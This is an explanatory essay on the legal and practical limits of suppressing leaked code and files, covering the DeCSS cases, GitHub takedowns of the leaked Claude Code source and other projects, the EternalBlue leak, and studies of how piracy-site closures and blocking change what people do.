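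At the trial that summer, Corley's lawyers argued that CSS was too weak to count as a lock that "effectively" controlled access. Kaplan replied that the law would then protect only locks that nobody could break, which do not need protection. The defendants also said that Linux users needed DeCSS to watch films they had bought. Kaplan found this irrelevant, because the law prohibited offering such a tool whatever its author's motive, and two companies already had licenses to make DVD players for Linux.

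### Kaplan's answer to the futility objection

Corley also argued that an order would be futile because DeCSS was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this had troubled him but gave several reasons for ruling against Corley anyway.

If widespread copying defeated an injunction, anyone who feared being sued would have a reason to get as many people as possible to copy the file first. Corley had done nearly that when he responded to the January order by calling for more mirrors and linking to them.

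Kaplan also said that a court's task is to deal with the people in front of it. A judge can forbid someone from burning a farmer's pasture even if a wildfire is coming and part of the pasture has already burned. Corley's website had many visitors, and on any given day someone who did not already have DeCSS might get it there. Finally, Kaplan expected the ruling to warn others that courts could act against them too.

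The argument about incentives is the strongest, though it concerns the authority of courts and not whether an order would keep anyone from getting DeCSS. The pasture comparison is weaker because burning more of a pasture does more damage, whereas a visitor who failed to find DeCSS on Corley's site could download the same program from another one. Kaplan's point about warning others is a prediction that the ruling would deter them, which can be tested against what people did afterward.

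### The ban on links

The studios now wanted the links to DeCSS removed as well. Kaplan reasoned that banning links would add little against American sites, because the studios could sue those directly. A ban would do more against foreign sites, which American courts might be unable to reach, because it could stop an American website from sending people to them.

He also saw a danger. If a website owner were responsible for everything on every page they linked to, people would stop linking. He therefore borrowed from libel law, which makes it hard for public figures to win cases against newspapers, and set a demanding test. A court can ban or punish a link only if there is clear and convincing evidence that those responsible for it:

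- know at the relevant time that the offending material is on the linked site,
- know that it is a circumvention tool that may not lawfully be offered, and
- create or keep the link for the purpose of spreading the tool.

A court would usually have to infer why someone had posted a link. Kaplan suggested that advertising a link as a way to get DeCSS would count against the person who posted it, and that a direct link to a page containing only the program would look worse than a link to the home page of a large site. Corley failed the test easily, because he had first promoted the links as a way to get free movies and later kept them to defeat the court's order.

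In the law-review article *The Freedom to Link?*, Petteys objects that two websites could publish the same link and only one of them would break the law. A news site that linked to DeCSS under a story about piracy might be safe, while a campaigner who thought all information should be free might not. Petteys thinks the risk of scaring people out of linking is serious enough that courts should ban links only in extraordinary circumstances. Kaplan's test protects most ordinary links, but under it people can't always tell in advance whether a court will believe their reasons for linking.

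Corley appealed and lost on November 28, 2001. Newman (2001), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, wrote for the appeals court that computer code can be speech, as the Sixth Circuit had held about encryption software the year before. But code can also make a machine do something at the click of a mouse, and the government may regulate that function. This distinction would matter in any dispute over banning model weights. Newman compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. He wrote that courts had to choose between "two unattractive alternatives", restricting some communication or accepting some illegal unscrambling. Congress had already chosen to restrict some communication, and the court upheld the bans on posting and linking. It did not decide whether a test for links had to be as strict as Kaplan's.

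The ruling also restricted people who had no interest in piracy. A film scholar who wanted short clips for a class might have the right to copy them, but could not lawfully get a tool to do it. Newman answered that they could film the screen with a camcorder.

### How the trade secret disappeared in California

DVD CCA's case in California rested on trade secret law, which protects information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. DVD CCA said that DeCSS contained its trade secrets and that Johansen had obtained them by breaking a license that forbade reverse-engineering the software. On January 21, 2000, the day after Kaplan's first order, the California trial judge banned the defendants from posting DeCSS. He worried, as Kaplan later did, that without a ban a thief could destroy any trade secret by posting it online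 quickly enough. He refused to ban links to DeCSS because he thought that would be too broad and too burdensome.

Only Andrew Bunner, a San Francisco programmer, appealed. An appeals court decided in 2001 that the order violated his right to free speech. The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), holding that a judge may order someone not to publish a trade secret. It assumed without deciding that a secret still existed in this case, and told the lower court to check.

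In January 2004, DVD CCA dropped its case against all the defendants and asked the California Court of Appeal to dismiss Bunner's appeal. The court refused because the same issue could come up again, and it ruled for Bunner on February 27.

The court explained that a secret can survive being posted on the internet if the posting is obscure or disappears quickly, because the owner's competitors may never see it. DeCSS had gone straight to a large audience that wanted it and copied it again, and hundreds of sites had posted it by the time DVD CCA sued. An order against disclosure could not help because the information was no longer secret. The owner of leaked model weights could face the same problem.

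DVD CCA had argued that Bunner should lose anyway if he knew the information came from someone who had obtained it improperly. The court pointed out that nearly everyone who hears about a famous leak also hears where it came from, so under this theory members of the public could break the law just by telling each other. It left open whether the person who first took a secret could still owe damages. It also stressed that its ruling was preliminary and based on limited evidence, which did not show when Bunner had posted the program.

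Kaplan and the California judges both worried that any internet user could destroy valuable intellectual property by posting it, and both quoted a judge who had expressed that concern in a 1995 case. They reached different results because they applied different laws. Under the DMCA, each offer of the tool is illegal no matter how many other people have already offered it, but trade secret law protects only information that is still secret. The futility objection therefore defeated the claim in California but not the one in New York, even though the same program was on the same websites.

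DVD CCA had little time, if any, to save its secret. DeCSS appeared on October 6, and the industry's lawyers learned about it on October 25. About ten days later, in the first week of November, news sites were telling readers that they could download it for free. The lawyers sent their first letters around then and went to court more than seven weeks after that. Even if they had sued on the first day, a single court could not have reached everyone involved. In a related case, the Supreme Court of California ruled that a Texas man who had posted the code could not be sued in California, according to CDRinfo's *Justices decree DVD show must go on*.

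### Johansen's acquittals

Norwegian authorities brought criminal charges against Johansen. Eaton-Salners writes that DVD CCA and the film studios' international association urged them to do so. An Oslo court acquitted him of all charges in January 2003, and an appeals court unanimously upheld the acquittal that December. DVD CCA dropped its California case less than a month later. Eaton-Salners suspects that the acquittal influenced that decision, although the trade secret claim was already in trouble.

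In the United States, a permanent court order barred Corley from posting or linking to DeCSS, although he had not written it and the person who had was acquitted at both of his trials in his own country.

### What individuals could still get

The lawsuits made little difference to anyone who wanted DeCSS. Salon's *A bug in the legal code?* (2000), published about four weeks after Kaplan's August ruling, put the total delay from the litigation at "about two seconds". The order forbade clickable links, so Corley had turned his list of more than 200 web addresses into plain text, which readers could copy and paste into a browser.

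That was partly a joke, and it describes someone already reading Corley's website. People who had never heard of the site would have had to search, but that was easy too. A brief filed for Bunner reported that a Google search for the program's name at the time of the California injunction turned up more than 100,000 sites that offered or discussed it. Eaton-Salners repeated the search in March 2004 and got more than 225,000 results. Many of these pages must have been news stories or arguments about the case, and the web itself was growing, so the numbers do not show that copies had doubled. But with so many results, it is hard to believe that an ordinary user with some interest in the program would have failed to find it.

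Using DeCSS was much harder than getting it. Copying and pasting the program took two seconds, but the studios' expert spent most of a day turning a DVD into a file he could trade. In 2000, slow connections and clumsy software probably did more to limit film piracy than any court order. Even if the courts had removed every copy of DeCSS, people could have used other programs to unscramble DVDs, though some did not work on every disc or did only part of the job.

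David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had testified for the defense, kept the best-known collection of alternative versions of DeCSS. He wanted to show that judges could not separate the code from the ideas in it. His online gallery had a description of the program in ordinary English, a picture of it, a dramatic reading and a song. Kaplan's order did not mention such versions because the studios had not asked him to include them. The studios' trade association had not contacted Touretzky when he spoke to Salon in September 2000. It later sent him letters demanding that he take DeCSS down, but had taken no further action, according to a Wired story quoted in Linux Today's *A Thorn in Hollywood's Side*. The gallery was still online in 2003.

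Others broke the rule more openly. By 2001, *Wired* magazine and MIT's *Technology Review* had both printed versions of the code, and the *Wall Street Journal* had published one of the encryption keys. *Other DeCSS Issues*, a lecture slide on the website of the computing association USENIX, lists several more offenders, including a copyright professor whose course website linked to sites with the program, and people who wore its code on T-shirts. According to the slide, all of them were breaking the law under the *Corley* decision. The film industry could not sue everyone on such a list, and suing some of them would have made it look foolish.

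The people sued over DeCSS mostly complied. Corley removed the file, Bunner apparently did the same after DVD CCA sued him, and Reimerdes and Kazan signed settlements, but some of the California defendants refused to take their copies down. It is harder to tell whether the ruling deterred others, as Judge Kaplan hoped. Some website owners probably did decide against posting DeCSS, but so many others were willing to post it that anyone looking for a copy could still find one.

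### Why companies had more to lose

The DMCA posed a greater risk to a company that wanted to build DeCSS into a product than to a student with a website. The company would have a name, an address and sales records. The law allows damages of up to $2,500 for each "offer" of a forbidden tool. Kaplan thought this almost impossible to apply to a free download that people were copying all over the world, but sales are easier to count. If a court treated each sale as an offer, a company that sold 10,000 copies could owe $25 million. Petteys notes that the criminal penalties, up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, apply only to people who break the law willfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. Someone who sold DeCSS could therefore risk prison under this law, unlike Corley's readers who put up mirrors for nothing.

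Manufacturers also depended on a license, which gave them the keys they needed to make DVD players but prohibited them from making machines that could copy the discs. They could make legal players by paying a modest fee and accepting some restrictions on design, so they had little reason to risk making illegal ones.

Linux was the difficult case because its supporters wanted an open-source player, one whose code anyone could read and change. The CSS license required manufacturers to keep the keys secret, which is hard in a program whose code is public. The two companies that Kaplan mentioned could make licensed players if they kept the protected parts hidden, but volunteers who wanted to share all their code could not. Their players would have to unscramble films without permission, as DeCSS did.

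Touretzky thought the ruling was foolish and the ban on links pointless, but he expected the ruling to keep Linux DVD players off mainstream computers. He told Salon that he would have liked people to be able to buy a Dell computer with one already installed, but that this would never happen if Kaplan's decision stood, and such players would have to stay underground. After the decision stood, anyone who knew where to look could still download the code, but a computer maker that installed an unlicensed player would have risked a lawsuit.

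## What happens when owners try to suppress leaked software?

Outsiders wrote DeCSS, so the film industry had to go to court and argue that the law forbade it. When a company's own code leaks, the company usually holds the copyright and can start by sending a takedown notice, a formal demand that a website remove copied material, instead of suing. The DMCA, the law that the studios relied on in New York, provides for these notices. Companies have sent them over leaked source code, unauthorized game software and, more recently, leaked model weights. Large websites remove the files quickly after a notice, but the effect on who ends up with the software has varied widely.

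### How a takedown notice works

A website that stores files for its users risks being sued when those users post copyrighted material. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, points out in its takedown policy that a single claim can bring damages of up to $150,000. The DMCA shields a host from such claims if it follows a set procedure. On GitHub, the procedure has five steps:

1. The owner checks that it holds the copyright, that it never licensed the copy, and that the copy is not fair use (a limited use that the law allows without permission).
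2. The owner sends GitHub a notice, under penalty of perjury, that identifies the original work and the copies. GitHub publishes the notice with personal details removed.
3. If the notice concerns only some of the files in a repository, the online folder that holds a project, GitHub gives the user about one business day to remove them. If the owner claims the whole repository, GitHub skips this step and disables it.
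4. A user who thinks the owner made a mistake can send a counter-notice, which GitHub passes on to the owner.
5. The owner then has 10 to 14 days to file a lawsuit. If it doesn't, GitHub puts the repository back.

GitHub checks that the paperwork is complete and mostly leaves the two sides to argue about who is right. Owners can therefore get material removed quickly without convincing a judge.

Sending a counter-notice carries legal risk. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* requires users to give their name, address and telephone number, swear that they believe the removal was a mistake, and agree that a US federal court can hear a case against them. Someone who knowingly posted leaked code can hardly swear to that truthfully. According to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*, GitHub processed more than 2,000 notices in 2024, and users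 contested or owners withdrew only 41 of them. Most of the notices may have been justified, but the risk of a lawsuit would keep challenges rare even if many were not.

The takedown procedure is much less effective when a project has many copies. On GitHub, a user can *fork* a repository, which creates a linked copy under the user's own account. GitHub used to disable every fork along with the original. It stopped in 2014 because many forks differ in important ways, and GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* required owners to investigate and list each fork they wanted removed.

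GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. The owner can check a sample of the forks and swear that, as far as it can tell, most or all of them infringe as much as the original does. GitHub may then disable the whole network, including thousands of repositories that nobody has opened. A few such notices can account for much of a year's takedowns. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub processed 2,661 notices affecting 47,228 repositories in 2025, and nearly half of those takedowns came in August and November.

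GitHub takes more care when an owner claims that a program breaks a digital lock, as DeCSS did. Its lawyers and engineers review the claim, and it contacts the developer before removing anything. If it can't tell whether the claim is valid, it leaves the program up. Such claims rose from 63 in 2020 to 645 in 2025. In *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court held that a service provider is not automatically liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it meant to encourage the infringement or materially contributed to it. Hosts can now resist doubtful notices with less legal risk, although they have little reason to resist one about code that plainly leaked.

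### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers. It runs on the user's computer, sends instructions and files to a Claude model, and carries out what the model proposes, such as editing a program. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 through npm, a public registry from which programmers install software. The release contained a source map, a debugging file that connects the compressed code a computer runs to the readable code people work on. Anyone could use this file to recover about 512,000 lines of source code. The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model.

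A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly spotted the file. By early the next day, a post on X linking to the code had more than 29 million views, according to HKU's *Claude's code* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) that human error in packaging the release caused the leak, not a security breach, and that no sensitive customer data was exposed. The company withdrew the release and asked GitHub to take down the copies.

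APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* quotes GitHub's entry as saying that it processed the takedown against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". GitHub used its rule for large networks because Anthropic had claimed that most forks infringed to the same extent as the original. Headlines soon referred to 8,100 takedown notices or 8,000 copies of the leaked code, both of which are misleading descriptions.

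Many of those repositories contained no leaked code and were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which developers are free to fork. According to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks, about 1.2% of the original number. That count excludes leaked copies on other websites and on people's own computers. The Innovation Attorney (2026), in *The Claude Source Code Leak*, notes that people had also put the code on decentralized platforms that no single takedown procedure could reach.

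### Whom the notices affected

The notices briefly disrupted innocent developers. One of them, known online as Theo, lost access to a fork in which he had only edited a set of instructions for the tool. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), the technology writer Gergely Orosz called this an abuse of the DMCA. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, replied that the company had not intended it and was working with GitHub to fix it. The damage was small because Anthropic backed down quickly. If it had refused, each developer would have had to send a counter-notice, risk a lawsuit and wait at least ten days to get the repository back.

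After the takedowns, casual readers found it harder to get a direct copy, and searching for one put them at risk of downloading malware. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories that appeared within 24 hours, some of them near the top of Google's results. Their downloads installed one program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and another that routed strangers' internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro sells security software and has an interest in alarming people, but it confirmed that only two of the 104 repositories created in the following week with related keywords distributed malware.

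The same criminals had been using other popular software as bait since February, so this danger existed before the takedowns. But the takedowns may have made it worse by removing the well-known copies and leaving people to search among unfamiliar ones. Either way, the risk of malware made the leaked software harder to obtain safely, mostly for people who couldn't inspect the code themselves.

The notices did little to keep Anthropic's plans from competitors. The code revealed dozens of features that the company had built but not released, including one that lets Claude Code keep working in the background while the user is away. It also revealed how Anthropic tried to stop rivals from training their own models on Claude's output. A competitor's engineers could learn all this in an afternoon, and they would still know it after the files were taken down. But the threat of a lawsuit gave established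 companies a reason not to put Anthropic's code into their own products. No public evidence shows how much any of them used what they had read.

Meanwhile, a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had published much of the same information without posting the leaked files. Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code overnight in a different programming language, Python. The new version, Claw-Code, drew 100,000 bookmarks and became the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), Jin wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown.

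Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does, so a company may lawfully write its own program to do the same job. To prove that they copied nothing, companies have traditionally used two teams. One studies the original and describes its functions, and the other, which has never seen the original, writes the new code. Jenkins doubts that an AI-assisted rewrite gives the same assurance, and thinks Claw-Code may legally be an adaptation that needs Anthropic's permission. No court has decided the question. Claw-Code was still online at the end of April, a month after the leak.

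### Windows and iBoot

In February 2004, parts of the Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 source code appeared on file-sharing networks. Microsoft sent warning letters to people downloading it, but the code stayed in circulation. Within days, someone who had read it published details of a flaw in an old version of Internet Explorer.

William Genovese, who ran a website from Connecticut, was the only person who went to prison for distributing the code. He had found a copy online rather than stealing it himself, and he offered it for sale while telling readers they could probably find it themselves if they looked hard. An investigator working for Microsoft paid him $20 for it, and an undercover FBI agent later bought it too. Prosecutors charged him with selling a stolen trade secret.

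Genovese argued that the code was already on the internet, as Andrew Bunner had argued about DeCSS in California, but the judge refused to dismiss the charge. Genovese had advertised the code as stolen and asked for money, so he evidently knew that it was not freely available. He pleaded guilty in 2005 and received a two-year sentence in January 2006. The case was a warning to anyone thinking of selling the code, but people who shared it anonymously for free were harder to find and left no record of payments.

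The leak also affected programmers who did not want to use it. Wine, a free project that lets Windows programs run on Linux, does not accept contributions from people who have seen Windows source code, because Microsoft could accuse them of copying it. Wine's developers would have had to stop contributing if they had read the leaked files. This deterrent worked without a lawsuit because the developers planned to publish their code under their own names.

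Apple faced a similar leak in February 2018, when someone posted the source code of iBoot to GitHub. iBoot starts an iPhone and checks that its operating system comes from Apple, so a flaw in it could help people break into the phone. Apple sent a takedown notice and GitHub removed the code within about a day, but copies survived elsewhere. To send the notice, Apple had to state that the code was its own, which confirmed that the leak was real.

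Apple's takedown notice made the leaked iBoot code harder to get for people who had just read about it in the news. It came too late to affect the specialists most likely to find a flaw. The code had already circulated among people who modify iPhones, and someone had posted it to Reddit months before. Apple said that the code was about three years old and that its products' security did not depend on keeping it secret. Rival phone makers had little use for the code because it was written for Apple's hardware.

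### Yuzu and Grand Theft Auto VI

Yuzu was a free program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on a computer, and its developers had published the code themselves rather than having it leaked. Nintendo sued them in February 2024, arguing that Yuzu broke the encryption on its games and encouraged piracy. A week later, the developers agreed to pay $2.4 million and stop working on Yuzu. They had set up a company and collected donations, so Nintendo knew whom to sue and what the developers stood to lose.

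Other programmers had already copied the code, and within days some released successors under new names. A Nintendo notice then led GitHub to disable about 8,500 copies of Yuzu that spring, and further notices that year removed successors including Suyu and Sudachi. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* reports that takedowns affected 18,472 projects in the first half of 2024, up from 6,358 in the previous six months, largely because of a single takedown. GitHub does not name the target, but Yuzu is the obvious candidate.

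Some successors moved to other hosts and carried on, so players could still get a working program. But Nintendo had driven away the people who knew the software best, and an emulator becomes less useful unless someone updates it for new games and new versions of the console's software. The settlement therefore slowed the project in a way that removing files could not have.

A dispute from November 2026 shows that a takedown may do little about the stolen files themselves. On November 20, the day after Grand Theft Auto VI went on sale for consoles, someone distributed stolen files from the Xbox version. The next day, a project called Leonida opened on GitHub to make that version run on PCs, for which the publisher, Take-Two, had not released the game. The Raytrace's *Take-Two asks GitHub to remove Grand Theft Auto VI PC project* (2026) reports that GitHub published Take-Two's notice on November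 24 and disabled a network of 3,007 repositories. Leonida had lasted three days. Its Discord chat server, which had nearly 180,000 members, also disappeared, according to Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down*.

Leonida reportedly contained none of the game's files and came with instructions for users to supply their own. Take-Two called this deliberately misleading because only the stolen files would work, according to 2game.info's *GTA VIの非公式PC移植をGitHubが一斉停止 Take-Twoの通知で3,007件* (2026). The takedown removed the easiest way to use the stolen files and split up the people working on the port, but it did not remove the files themselves. Like Apple, Take-Two had to confirm the theft publicly to get its notice processed. Rockstar, the Take-Two studio that made the game, had not previously confirmed it, according to Output Lag's *GTA 6’s unofficial PC port lasted three days*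 (2026).

### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

All of these owners wanted to protect a product. The NSA faced a different problem on April 14, 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of the agency's tools for breaking into computers. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in how Windows computers share files to take control of a machine over a network, without anyone having to click a link or open a file.

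Takedown notices could not have helped much. Work by federal employees has no copyright in the United States, so the NSA had a weak claim, and sending a notice would have confirmed where the tools came from. More importantly, an attacker needed only one copy, and copies had spread around the world within hours. Takedowns would more likely have hindered the security researchers trying to understand the files than the attackers.

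Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on March 14, reportedly after a warning from the NSA. Organizations had 31 days to install it before the tools became public, and another 28 before attackers released WannaCry on May 12. This program used EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next, encrypted the files on each and demanded payment for the key. The attack, which the United States later blamed on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments.

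Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for 59 days. The patch protected a computer from EternalBlue however many people had the tool, but a single attacker who had it could still exploit unpatched computers. Some organizations still ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported for ordinary customers, and the company released an emergency patch for it only after the attack had begun. WannaCry slowed when a British researcher registered a web address that the program checked before doing damage.

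Patching was not a complete defense. NotPetya, which struck that June, also used EternalBlue, but once inside a network it could steal passwords and use them to spread to patched computers. Even so, the warning to Microsoft and the patch that followed did far more good than any attempt to recover the tools could have.

### What made the difference

An owner has the best chance if it finds the leak before a large audience does. Anthropic had already dealt with a similar leak of Claude Code in February 2025, when an early version of the tool exposed its code and Anthropic removed the release and took the public code down, according to Fortune (2026). The second time, an outsider announced the leak to a much larger audience, so Anthropic was behind from the start. The early posting of iBoot on Reddit attracted little attention for months, which fits the California court's view that an obscure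 posting need not destroy a secret. Apple could have used those months to act more quietly.

The number of initial copies also matters. A stolen file may start with one thief and a few friends, whom investigators have some chance of identifying. Anthropic sent its code to everyone who installed the faulty release, so many people had the source map on their computers before they knew it was there. Withdrawing the release stopped new downloads but could not delete those files. The number of copies made no difference in the case of EternalBlue, because one was enough.

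Owners have more power over leaked software when it is mainly valuable to legitimate businesses. A computer maker that sold machines with leaked Windows code would have attracted Microsoft's lawyers, and Genovese's attempt to make money from the code helped investigators find him. Games and emulators appeal to millions of individuals who don't need to sell anything or publish under their own names. Publishers can scare off the developers and remove convenient downloads, but they can hardly sue every player. Businesses are also much harder to deter when they can profit from reading leaked code without using it openly.

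Rewriting used to be slow enough to protect the owner. Volunteers started Wine in 1993 and are still working on it, partly because Windows is enormous and partly because they have to avoid copying it. Jin used an AI coding tool to reproduce the core of Claude Code overnight, although the core is not the finished product. The owner has to argue that a rewrite borrows too much of the original's design, because it can't swear that the rewrite is a direct copy. A developer willing to fight can make the owner prove that claim in court.

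## Does making a file harder to get reduce how many people use it?

Copies of DeCSS and of Claude Code's source stayed online, but nobody counted the people who looked for them and gave up. Economists have measured something similar for pirated films, using records of what thousands of people did online before and after a pirate site closed. Their studies show how much people's behavior changes when files become harder to get, and how long the change lasts.

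### The darknet paper

In 2002, three years after Napster made it easy to swap music online, four Microsoft engineers considered whether anyone could stop file sharing. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people pass copied files around, from handing a friend a disk to joining a file-sharing network. They made three assumptions:

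1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

On these assumptions, copy protection only has to fail once, because after one expert unlocks a film, everyone else can copy the result. The engineers saw no technical obstacle to darknets becoming faster and easier to use, and they expected efficient ones to survive for at least some users, and possibly for the whole population. They wrote that a company competing with a darknet had to offer "convenience and low cost rather than additional security". A stronger lock could drive buyers away, because a locked song costs money and does less than the free copy.

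The engineers still thought enforcement had some effect. A darknet needs a way to put files in, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a search tool, and lawsuits had done the most damage to search. Napster's users kept the songs on their own computers, but Napster ran the index, and people left when courts made it remove songs from that index. Without any public index, people would share mainly with friends. If those circles of friends never overlapped, even weak copy protection would work well, but the engineers expected enough overlap for popular files to spread anyway.

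The paper therefore does not rule out that making a file harder to get reduces how many people use it. Films were then so large, according to the paper, that only very determined or price-sensitive people would download one instead of renting it for a few dollars.

### Closing Megaupload and kino.to

Megaupload was a site where users stored files, many of them pirated films, and shared links to them. The US Justice Department shut it down on January 19, 2012, and within days nobody could download any of its 25 petabytes of files. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared 12 countries with different levels of Megaupload use. In the month before the closure, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with less than 2% in the United States. If the closure pushed people toward legal films, sales should have risen more in countries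 like Spain, and they did. Danaher and Smith estimated that major studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals was 6.5% to 8.5% higher over the next 18 weeks than it would have been otherwise. They did not measure how much piracy fell.

German police had closed a different kind of site, kino.to, in June 2011. It organized links to films and television episodes, but nearly all the files were on other companies' servers and stayed online. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany and 5,000 each in France, Italy and Britain, where hardly anyone used kino.to.

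Before the raid, kino.to received 79% of visits to German pirate streaming sites. Its former users cut their visits to pirate sites by only about 27%, because many switched to other sites. Across all the Germans in the sample, visits fell by 4.5% compared with the other countries, and legal viewing did not rise overall. A new site called kinoX.to and an older rival, movie2k.to, soon each had about a third of the market.

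The raid also attracted new users to piracy. Germans who had never visited kino.to but read news about its closure increased their visits to pirate sites by about 35%. The effect came mainly from articles that named other pirate sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Only 100 people in the sample had read the news without ever having visited kino.to, and those who clicked on such articles may already have been curious about piracy. Still, the result gives some support to the suspicion that the DeCSS lawsuits publicized the program.

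### Blocking one site or many

Governments can't always seize a foreign site's servers, so courts in many countries order internet providers to block the site instead. The site and its files stay online, and the providers' customers can still reach them through a mirror (a copy of the site at another address) or a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

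Dutch courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a popular index of files that users download in pieces from one another through BitTorrent. Poort, Leenheer and colleagues surveyed consumers and monitored BitTorrent traffic for their paper *Baywatch*. A few people reported downloading less, but the share of the Dutch population that downloaded from illegal sources did not change. A court relied on these findings when it lifted the block, according to TorrentFreak (2014).

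Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, suspected that the number of sites blocked mattered. Britain blocked The Pirate Bay in May 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The blocks applied to nearly every British customer at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users, whom the blocks affected less. For the 2014 round, they had monthly browsing records from 24,620 people.

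After the 2012 block, heavy users of The Pirate Bay visited other BitTorrent sites and VPN services more, and the block produced no lasting rise in legal viewing. But after the later rounds of blocking, people who had used the blocked sites visited paid streaming services more than they otherwise would have, by about 8% in 2013 and 7% to 12% in 2014. In 2014 they also made fewer visits to the pirate sites that remained open, but those visits had already been falling, so the researchers made no claim about the size of that effect.

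These percentages represent a small absolute change. In 2014, the rise was 0.16 to 0.25 visits to legal services a month per affected person, or about one extra visit every four to six months. Across millions of households, that may still be valuable to a film company. The researchers' center at Carnegie Mellon University receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, which campaigns for site blocking, though they say the association had no control over the work.

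The difference between blocking one site and blocking many could be due to deterrence, if a large round of blocks frightened people, or to friction, if it made pirated films harder to find. Danaher and colleagues favored friction because, in the 2013 data, visits to unblocked storage sites like Megaupload fell while visits to unblocked BitTorrent sites did not. Fear of the law should have reduced both. But several of the blocked sites had listed links to files on the storage sites, so blocking them made those files harder to find. BitTorrent users did not need the lists. This is good evidence for friction, though BitTorrent users may also have been harder to scare.

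Other studies in the same review found similar effects. In a randomized experiment, moving pirate links lower in search results led more people to watch films legally. When a company had pirated books taken off websites and out of search results, sales of the affected titles rose by 15%.

### Newer evidence

Most of the same researchers repeated the British study in India and Brazil for a 2024 working paper, which TorrentFreak describes in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. Visits to legal services rose by 8.1% after India blocked 380 sites in December 2019, and by 3.1% after it blocked 173 more in September 2020. After Brazil blocked 174 sites in July 2021, visits to legal services rose by 5.2%, but people also visited unblocked pirate sites more.

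An older Brazilian case suggests that blocking many sites at once isn't always necessary to increase legal viewing. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) examined the November 2015 closure of MegafilmesHD, the country's most popular pirate site, which held only links, as kino.to had. In a panel of 2,557 people, it found that the site's users increased their visits to similar pirate sites by 20% but also visited Netflix 6% more. They may have struggled to find an equally good replacement because MegafilmesHD had a Portuguese interface and specialized in films dubbed or subtitled in Portuguese. Brazilians could also subscribe to Netflix by then, while Germans in 2011 had no comparable service. How easily people can switch to the next-best source probably matters more than how many sites close.

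In the study, students and unemployed people were the least likely to move to Netflix, presumably because of the price. Men were more likely than women to find another pirate site.

Blocking also affects people who have never pirated anything. Italy's Piracy Shield system requires internet providers to block a reported address within 30 minutes. According to APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025), the system has repeatedly blocked legitimate services, including Google Drive. Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith (2026) reviewed blocking across the European Union in *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* and found that it carries a substantial risk of harmful side effects and that its success against piracy is doubtful.

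### How long the effects lasted

The kino.to closure had its strongest effect in the first five weeks. By the end of the year, visits to pirate sites in Germany had almost returned to their earlier level, although kino.to's former users still visited such sites less than before. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take pirates to court raised music sales by 36% for six months. Sales then returned to normal as enforcement weakened.

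Nobody knows how long the British effect lasted, because the researchers had only three months of data after each round. Longer studies are difficult because people keep dropping out of the panels that record their browsing. The researchers acknowledged that the effect might fade as people found new pirate sites and learned to trust them. An Italian study of more than two dozen blocked sites found that users relapsed, according to TorrentFreak. Portugal still has a serious piracy problem after blocking thousands of sites, according to TorrentFreak's *Portugal Remains a Piracy Hotspot Despite Blocking Thousands of Sites*, but it might have had more piracy without the blocks.

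### Who gives up: an illustration

A simple model with invented numbers makes sense of these results. Suppose 1,000 people want a file, and each has a limit on the effort they will spend to get it. Four hundred would spend up to 5 minutes, 300 up to half an hour, 200 up to three hours, and 90 up to two days. The last ten would spend months. If getting the file takes effort *c*, the number of people who get it, *N*(*c*), is the number whose limit is at least *c*.

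| Effort needed | People who give up | People who get the file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20 minutes | 400 | 600 |
| 2 hours | 700 | 300 |
| 1 day | 900 | 100 |
| 1 week | 990 | 10 |

People use the easiest source they know of, so *c* depends on the easiest one still available. If twenty sites offer the file and each takes two or three minutes to use, closing one site won't make anyone give up. Closing all twenty might raise the effort to 20 minutes, and 400 people would give up. Real users also know of different sources. In Germany, people who already used other pirate sites alongside kino.to switched to those sites more readily than people who had used only kino.to.

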